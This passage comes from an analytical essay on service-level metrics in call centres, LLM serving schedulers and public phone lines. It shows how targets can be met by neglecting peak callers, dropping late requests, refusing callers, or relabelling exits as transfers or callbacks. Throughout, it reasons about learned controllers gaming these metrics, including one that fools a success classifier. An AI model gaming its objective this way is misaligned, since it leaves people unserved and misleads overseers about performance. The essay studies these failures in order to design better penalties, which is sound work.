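- Servers answer only as many callers as necessary to keep the queue at ten or fewer, and return callers to the queue when there is room.

With 15 callers in the centre, the first policy has ten in service and five waiting, and together they leave at 10 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 = 10 a minute. The second has five in service and ten waiting, so the total rate is 12.5 a minute. With six callers in the centre, the first policy has all six in service and they leave at 3 a minute, while the second has all six waiting and they leave at 6 a minute.

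In a long-run calculation that includes random arrivals, calls and hang-ups, the first policy exceeds the threshold about 0.8% of the time and the second about 0.09%. The second therefore has roughly a ninth of the cost, but it completes calls for only about 4% of callers, compared with 61% under the first.

Atar and colleagues present their example as a heuristic argument, not a theorem. The example also depends on a cost that does not rise with each additional person in the queue. They showed with their coupling argument that a linear queue cost removes this incentive if servers can interrupt calls.

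### Contracts that reward neglect at busy times

A call centre that works for several clients can meet a percentage target by choosing when to let calls wait too long. In *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, Milner and Olsen (2008) studied a centre that served both contract and non-contract customers and gave contract customers priority only in off-peak hours, when priority matters least.

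Suppose a client's customers make 1,000 calls a day, 200 of them at the busiest time. The centre can meet a target of answering 80% promptly by answering the other 800 on time and ignoring the 200. When many agents are free, answering a contract call promptly causes little delay to other callers. At the peak, every contract call that jumps the queue delays someone else, so the centre uses its allowance of late calls then.

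Using an approximation for heavily loaded centres, Milner and Olsen show that this behaviour is rational under contracts based on a percentile of delay, which are common in the industry. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Some phone agreements have a catch*, Olsen explains that the centre has no contractual duty to treat the remaining 20% of calls well. But good service to non-contract customers may bring in more revenue. The client's customers can therefore get worse service than if the client had signed no contract.

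The contracts that Milner and Olsen prefer include a term for the second moment of delay, which is the average of the squared waits. In the example, suppose the 800 calls have no wait and the 200 wait 10 minutes each. The average wait is 2 minutes and the average squared wait is 20. If all 1,000 callers waited 2 minutes instead, the average wait would be the same but the average squared wait would be 4. A percentile target favours the first arrangement, while the second moment favours the second.

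Milner and Olsen compare contracts by the mean, variance and outer percentiles of delay for both groups of customers. They argue that a second-moment term would benefit contract customers and be fairer. According to the university's account, the client could benefit greatly without undue strain on the call centre.

When waits are squared, each extra minute adds more to the total than the one before, so the first minute adds 1 and the eleventh adds 21. This gives the centre a reason to answer the caller who has waited longest, but it also means the controller avoids a larger addition to the total if that caller hangs up. A second-moment term therefore still needs an abandonment penalty or limit.

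As with an abandonment limit, measuring shorter periods would also discourage neglect at the peak, and Baron and Milner propose a period-based agreement.

### Goodput in language-model serving

Companies that run large language models face a similar scheduling problem. Users' requests wait for a share of the processors, and the model then produces its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Operators set limits on the time to the first token and on the pace of the rest. Goodput is the number of requests per second that meet these limits.

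Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, point out that dropping a request partway through can raise goodput. They write the measure as

goodput = (total tokens in requests that met every deadline)/T,

where T is the length of the measurement period. One late token reduces a request's contribution to zero. Finishing the answer then uses processor time without earning anything, so a scheduler that maximises goodput should drop the request and start another.

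They propose a smooth version, in which a late answer keeps some of its value. The benefit of a request with n tokens is

n − α f(l),

where l is how far the answer falls behind the user at the worst moment, f converts that delay into a loss, and α sets how much the loss matters. Smooth goodput is the sum of these benefits divided by T.

To find l, Wang and colleagues give each token a deadline based on how fast the user can read. If token i arrives at time tᵢ and its deadline is dᵢ, then l is the largest value of tᵢ − dᵢ. They use the largest delay rather than the average because a user who has already waited doesn't get that time back when the system catches up.

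Suppose f is the delay in seconds and α is 5, the value used in the paper's experiments. A 200-token answer that falls 4 seconds behind then has a benefit of 200 − 5 × 4 = 180, whereas its value under ordinary goodput would be zero.

With this choice of f, however, the benefit becomes negative after 40 seconds, or after 2 seconds for a ten-token answer. If a dropped request scores zero, the scheduler again scores higher by dropping requests that are late enough, starting with those that have the shortest answers. The designer would have to penalize drops separately or choose an f that levels off before the benefit reaches zero.

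Wang and colleagues tested the measure on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with the Qwen2-7B model on a single graphics processor. As they raised the request rate to 9 a second, throughput grew until the system was full, then leveled off. Smooth goodput also rose at first but fell once users had to wait a long time, a decline that a provider looking only at throughput would miss.

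They also found that holding back finished tokens and releasing them at a steady pace improved an existing measure by shortening the longest gaps between tokens, but did not reduce the time users spent with nothing to read. They mostly rescored existing methods and did not train a scheduler on smooth goodput, so their experiments do not show how many late requests such a scheduler would finish.

### Fairness beside goodput

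Long prompts take more processor time than short ones, so a scheduler can meet more targets by letting long prompts miss theirs. *Cascade* (Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues, August 2026) reported this effect for the Llama-3-405B model. For prompts under 1,000 tokens, a rule that favoured short requests met 83.4% of targets, compared with 62.8% for a rule that served first the requests with the least time to spare. For prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the short-first rule met 16.3%, compared with 34.2% for the other rule.

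Because short requests are much more common, the overall figure hides most of this difference. Adnan and colleagues therefore divide requests into six groups by prompt length and report Jain's fairness index beside goodput. If Aᵢ is the share of group i that meets its target and there are n groups, the index is

(A₁ + … + Aₙ)²/[n(A₁² + … + Aₙ²)].

It equals 1 if every group does equally well, and 1/n if only one group ever meets its target.

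The index can be high even when one group does badly. In the running example, serving class A first and the newest callers first within each class gives service levels of 100% for class A and 50% for class B. The index is then 0.9, although half of class B's callers never get an answer. It would be 1 if both classes had a service level of 10%. When there are only a few groups, the individual service levels are more informative than the index.

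Cascade, Adnan and colleagues' scheduler, estimates how long each request can wait and still meet its target. On average it achieved 10.4 times the goodput of vLLM's first-come, first-served rule and 1.8 times that of QoServe, another 2026 scheduler. It missed 76% fewer targets than vLLM's rule and 31% fewer than QoServe. Adnan and colleagues obtained these results in a simulator that replayed real request records. They also found that QoServe met many of its targets by putting off long requests.

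Cascade also shifts priority towards short requests as the queue grows. In one of the paper's examples, ten requests need 6 seconds each, sixty need 0.1 seconds each, and all have a target of 9 seconds. Serving the requests with the least time to spare first would meet only one target. Cascade completes all sixty short requests in the first 6 seconds, which leaves too little time for any of the long ones.

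Cascade moves requests that have missed their target to the back of the queue but never drops them. In a test with the Llama-3-70B model, the median time to the first token was 0.52 seconds, but a tenth of requests waited at least 3,587 seconds, or about an hour. Few people would wait that long for a chatbot to start replying. The scheduler's objective counts only requests that meet their targets, so it does not fall when a late user gives up.

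Other systems refuse requests outright. According to Adnan and colleagues, Mooncake rejects some early when it predicts a heavy load, and SLOs-Serve admits only requests whose targets it can meet. Dropping or rejecting a request is the system's action, whereas abandoning one is the user's, even if the system caused it by making them wait. The operator can therefore record every drop, penalize the scheduler for it or forbid dropping altogether. Penalizing only drops would give the scheduler an incentive to leave late requests at the back of the queue until their users cancelled.

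## Departures that the price does not cover

The controller incurs a penalty only when the system records an abandonment, whether that penalty is a fixed amount, the customer's value or a multiplier. A caller who hears a busy signal also gets no service, but the system records that exit under another name, often without penalizing the controller.

### Turning callers away

Suppose the controller may refuse arriving callers at a cost of b each. Admitting a class-i caller raises the expected future cost from J(x) to J(x + eᵢ), so the controller refuses when

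b < J(x + eᵢ) − J(x).

As in the departure test, the right-hand side covers the caller's own wait and the delay they cause to others, plus the abandonment penalty multiplied by the chance that the caller hangs up. A higher penalty therefore makes refusal more attractive, unless the designer also raises b.

In the emptying queue with two-minute calls, a newcomer who finds six people waiting would wait 14 minutes, and one who finds seven would wait 16. With b = 15, the controller admits the first and refuses the second.

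In the running example with b = 0, the controller admits only callers whom a server can take at once. If all ten servers stay busy, the fluid calculation gives 12 to 14 answered calls and 2 to 4 refusals a minute. Recorded waiting and abandonment are zero, whatever the penalty p. The centre meets a 10% limit on abandonment, which was impossible without refusals, and answers every admitted caller within 20 seconds.

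The real number of refusals would be higher in such a small centre because, without a queue, a server who finishes a call is idle until the telephone rings. If the controller admits everyone who finds a free server, Erlang's loss formula, the standard result for systems without a waiting room, gives a refusal rate of 30%, or about 4.8 callers a minute. This policy has a cost of zero under the objective, as would refusing everybody, so the objective doesn't discourage refusals.

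### The same price for refusal and abandonment

Setting b equal to p stops the controller from avoiding the penalty by refusing people, but refusal still saves the waiting cost. In the running example, an A caller whom the centre never serves costs 10 + p if queued and p if refused. A B caller costs 1 + p if queued and p if refused.

The controller therefore refuses everyone it cannot serve, at a cost of p per refusal. Serving class B first keeps refusals to a minimum of 2 a minute, so for any positive p the controller does this and refuses a quarter of class A. The break-even penalty of 8 disappears because it came from waiting costs that the centre no longer incurs.

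Refusing callers can be an improvement. At p = 5 without refusals, the controller serves class A first and loses 4 B callers a minute. With refusals at the same price, 2 people a minute go unserved instead of 4, and nobody waits without getting an answer. If an answer is worth 10 to each caller, as before, total welfare is 140 a minute, compared with 120 when class A queues. A busy signal may be better for a caller than ten minutes on hold followed by no answer. The harm comes from leaving refusals unpenalized, which gives the controller no incentive to limit them.

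Even when prices are equal, the losses still fall on the callers whose problems take longest to resolve. The controller also still has an incentive to refuse callers unless b, the price of a refusal, exceeds the total cost of a caller who waits in the queue and is never served.

In the main experiment of *Admission Control of Quasi-Reversible Queueing Systems*, the controller earns nothing from customers who are rejected or who abandon. Three classes of customer arrive equally often at three servers, and completed services earn 1, 2 and 16 respectively. Class 3 is the least patient and can use only one server, which it shares with class 2. After ten million steps, the best learned policy admitted almost everyone in classes 1 and 3 but rejected some of class 2, probably because this kept the shared server free for class 3. When class 3 was instead the most patient, the simpler learned policies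 moved towards admitting everyone.

Another example in the same paper has no abandonment. Each customer present incurs a holding cost of 1 per unit of time, and the reward for admitting a customer is 3 for class 1 and 6 for class 2. Rejecting a class-1 customer forgoes the reward of 3, which has the same effect as a refusal cost of 3. When class-1 customers arrived at a rate of 0.5 and class-2 customers at a rate of 1, the optimal policy rejected every class-1 customer.

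Fackrell, Gupta and Taylor (2025), in *Minimising Numbers of Losses and Abandonments in Small Call Centres*, worked with a company that was struggling to meet its targets for blocked and abandoned calls, although its agents were often free. Their model has a separate penalty for each kind of loss, but all four numerical examples set the penalty for a blocked call to zero. In the first example, a centre has nine agents and room for ten callers, including those in service. The best policy loses about 3.5 callers an hour to abandonment and blocks fewer than 0.3% of callers, so the zero penalty hardly matters. The policies also only assign calls to agents and do not decide whom to admit. But if a designer used the same objective to choose the size of the waiting room, a smaller one would tend to score better.

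### Exits under another name

The price on abandonment does not cover balking, which is when callers decide not to join the queue. Suppose class A has priority and half of the B callers balk after hearing a discouraging announcement. The two servers left for class B can answer the other 4 a minute, so the centre records no waiting and no abandonment, even though 4 people a minute get no service, as before.

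*Estimating Customer Impatience in a Service System With Unobserved Balking* shows how a firm could estimate such losses from the recorded queue length alone, when customers learn their delay on arrival and leave if it exceeds their patience. The method relies on fewer people joining when the delay is long. If 8 callers a minute join when there is no wait, and 4 join when the wait is a minute, about half are unwilling to wait that long. A controller that always announced long waits would prevent this comparison, because the centre would never observe how many callers join when there is no wait.

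Transfers can hide losses too. Suppose class B is served first, leaving six servers for class A, and transferring a caller to another department takes ten seconds. Those six servers can clear the queue by answering 5.6 A calls a minute and transferring 2.4. If the centre counts a transfer as a completed call, its recorded losses fall to zero, and any later hang-ups appear in the other department's figures.

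A promise to call back also ends the recorded wait. If the controller offered callbacks to the A callers it could not serve, at 2 a minute, the centre would have 120 calls to return after an hour, and in lasting overload its agents would have no spare time to make them. The designer can prevent this by continuing to apply the holding cost until an agent reaches the customer.

### Customers who leave without a signal

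Sometimes the system does not know that a customer has gone. At a delicatessen counter, customers take numbered tickets, and the staff learn that someone has left only when they call that person's number. Jennings and Pender (2019), in *Comparisons of Ticket and Standard Queues*, point out that the number of outstanding tickets is therefore an upper bound on the number of people waiting.

Jennings and Pender prove that ticket queues and ordinary queues behave almost identically when the service is busy and customers are fairly patient. The difference is larger in the running example. With class A first and tickets called in order of arrival, 4 B callers would be waiting but about 5.5 B tickets would be outstanding. With class B first, 20 A callers would be waiting and 23 A tickets would be outstanding. A controller that was charged a holding cost for each outstanding ticket, instead of each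 waiting caller, would put class A first until the penalty passed about 8.7, instead of 8. The inflated count can also deter new arrivals, because customers in Jennings and Pender's model decide whether to join based on the number of tickets ahead of them.

Text-based customer service may never detect a departure, whereas a ticket system eventually detects each one. A customer types a question, waits, and puts the phone away without closing the app. An agent later replies, gets no answer and closes the conversation. The timing records look the same as they would if the agent had solved the problem and the customer hadn't replied.

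In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) found this ambiguous pattern in 3% to 70% of conversations at 17 companies, with an average of 22%. The abstract describes these figures as the share of customers who abandon silently, but they are upper bounds, because some of these customers received help.

The researchers studied about 333,000 conversations from one US telecommunications company to find out how many customers had left. They read a random sample of 650 ambiguous conversations, labelled each as served or abandoned, and trained a classifier on most of the labels.

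| Share of all customers | |
|---|---|
| Closed the app while waiting, so the company recorded an abandonment | 5.1% |
| Left silently, according to the classifier | 12.6% |
| Total abandonment | 17.7% |

The company's own figure was therefore less than a third of the estimate. The classifier misjudged 20% of the conversations in one test and 9% in another, but the hand-labelled sample alone gives a similar total of about 16.7%.

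Silent departures also distorted the recorded waits. The company believed that customers who abandoned had waited 7.3 minutes on average, whereas Castellanos and colleagues put the average at 15.9 minutes. Nobody knows when a silent customer left, so the higher figure may include time after some had gone.

If a controller at this company were penalized for each recorded abandonment, it would be penalized for only about 29% of all abandonments. A designer who wanted an average penalty of 8 could set the penalty for each recorded one at 28, but this works only if the same share of abandonments is silent in every class. Suppose the centre in the running example recorded all of class A's hang-ups and 29% of class B's. The indices would be 10 + p for class A and about 2 + 0.58p for class B, so no common penalty p would put class B first. A reward for completed conversations would be worse, because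 the controller would earn it for customers who had left silently.

Customers who have gone also take up agents' time. At the telecommunications company, agents spent an average of 20 minutes on each silent departure before the last message, partly because company policy required them to try again at least twice, ten minutes apart. Conversations could then stay open until the system closed them after two hours of inactivity. Altogether, absent customers took up 15.3% of the agents' capacity for conversations.

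Castellanos and colleagues suggest giving suspected silent leavers a lower priority as one remedy, although they concede that this may seem unfair to anyone who is still waiting. The longer wait also makes such a person more likely to leave, which would then seem to confirm the prediction.

Closing inactive conversations sooner would also free capacity. Castellanos, Daw and colleagues (2024) describe how a long inactivity limit wastes capacity, while a short one risks cutting off customers who still want help. A controller that chose the limit and earned a reward for each closed conversation could increase its reward by making the limit very short.

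### How public telephone lines count

The following cases from government telephone lines show how much the definition of a wait can matter. The accounts do not mention learned controllers, but a designer could easily put the same official measures into a reward.

The US Social Security Administration publishes an average speed of answer for its national number. McIntyre (2026), in *Social Security Wait Time Jumps To An Hour*, reports that it fell from 27.9 to 15.9 minutes in a year. According to the press account he quotes, the agency counts callers who immediately ask for a callback as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) also says the measure masks longer waits. A summary of the same article in Briefly adds that the calculation leaves out people who hang up or get a busy signal.

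*Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General that followed a senator's concerns, examined the accuracy of these figures, among other things. The agency's press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), quotes the audit as finding the published metrics accurate. This does not contradict the criticism, because an agency can correctly calculate an average under a definition that leaves out much of the waiting.

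Suppose three-quarters of callers ask for a callback at once and get it two hours later, while the rest hold for an hour. The published average wait would be 15 minutes, but callers would take an average of 1 hour 45 minutes to reach a person. A controller trained to minimize the published average would be rewarded for moving every caller to a callback, however late the callbacks were.

In their model of Missouri's food-assistance lines, Daw and colleagues treat callers who abandoned, lost the connection or were blocked as one group of lost customers, which avoids giving the same outcome different names. But applicants who could not get through were also recorded elsewhere as having failed to complete a required interview. Nearly half of all denied applications were procedural denials of this kind, and a judge ruled that the failures had violated applicants' right to due process. A penalty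 on abandoned calls would not have covered an applicant who was disconnected and then lost benefits.

### Charging for every arrival not served

Instead of pricing each exit separately, a designer can charge for the difference between the number of people who tried to get service and the number who received it. If N people arrive each minute and the centre serves S of them, the charge is

p(N − S).

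Refusing a caller or forgetting a callback no longer avoids the penalty. Easy automated contacts do not reduce it, because each one adds 1 to both N and S. The controller still prefers refusing people to letting them wait, and still refuses those with the longest calls, as it does when b equals p. The designer also has to measure N and S in a way the controller cannot influence.

The count for N has to start before the controller can act, which means before any announcement, menu or busy signal. The telephone company's record of attempted calls might work if the centre can get it, but it would count a person who redials ten times as ten people. No record includes people who have heard about the waits and don't call.

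Measuring S requires evidence that each person got help. A callback should count only when an agent reaches the customer, and a transfer only when someone deals with the request. One way to apply the rule is to charge p on arrival and refund it when this evidence appears. The controller is then penalized for missing records instead of benefiting from them. But the refund may come hours after the decision that earned it, so the learning algorithm again has to work out which decision mattered.

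Sampling can check the total with moderate effort. The 650 conversations that Castellanos and colleagues labelled are enough to estimate the share of silent departures at that company to within about one percentage point. Reading them would take about 33 hours if each took three minutes. Separate estimates for several classes would need a sample of similar size from each.

A sample of conversations gives only an average, while training a controller requires a penalty for each customer. A classifier can supply that penalty, but a controller trained on its output may learn to produce conversations that the classifier wrongly labels as successful service. The designer would have to keep reading new samples to catch this.

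Reading conversations also reveals nothing about people who never reached the queue, but someone can make test calls to learn about their experience. Daw and colleagues cite a check in which a senator's office called Social Security every hour, found waits of 100 minutes, and reached a representative on only half of its calls. They also note that the US tax agency once used test callers to evaluate its own lines, though the questions were artificial. Test calls take much more time than reading old conversations. At 100 minutes each, 650 calls would take more than 1,000 hours and would measure a 50% success rate only to within about four percentage points.
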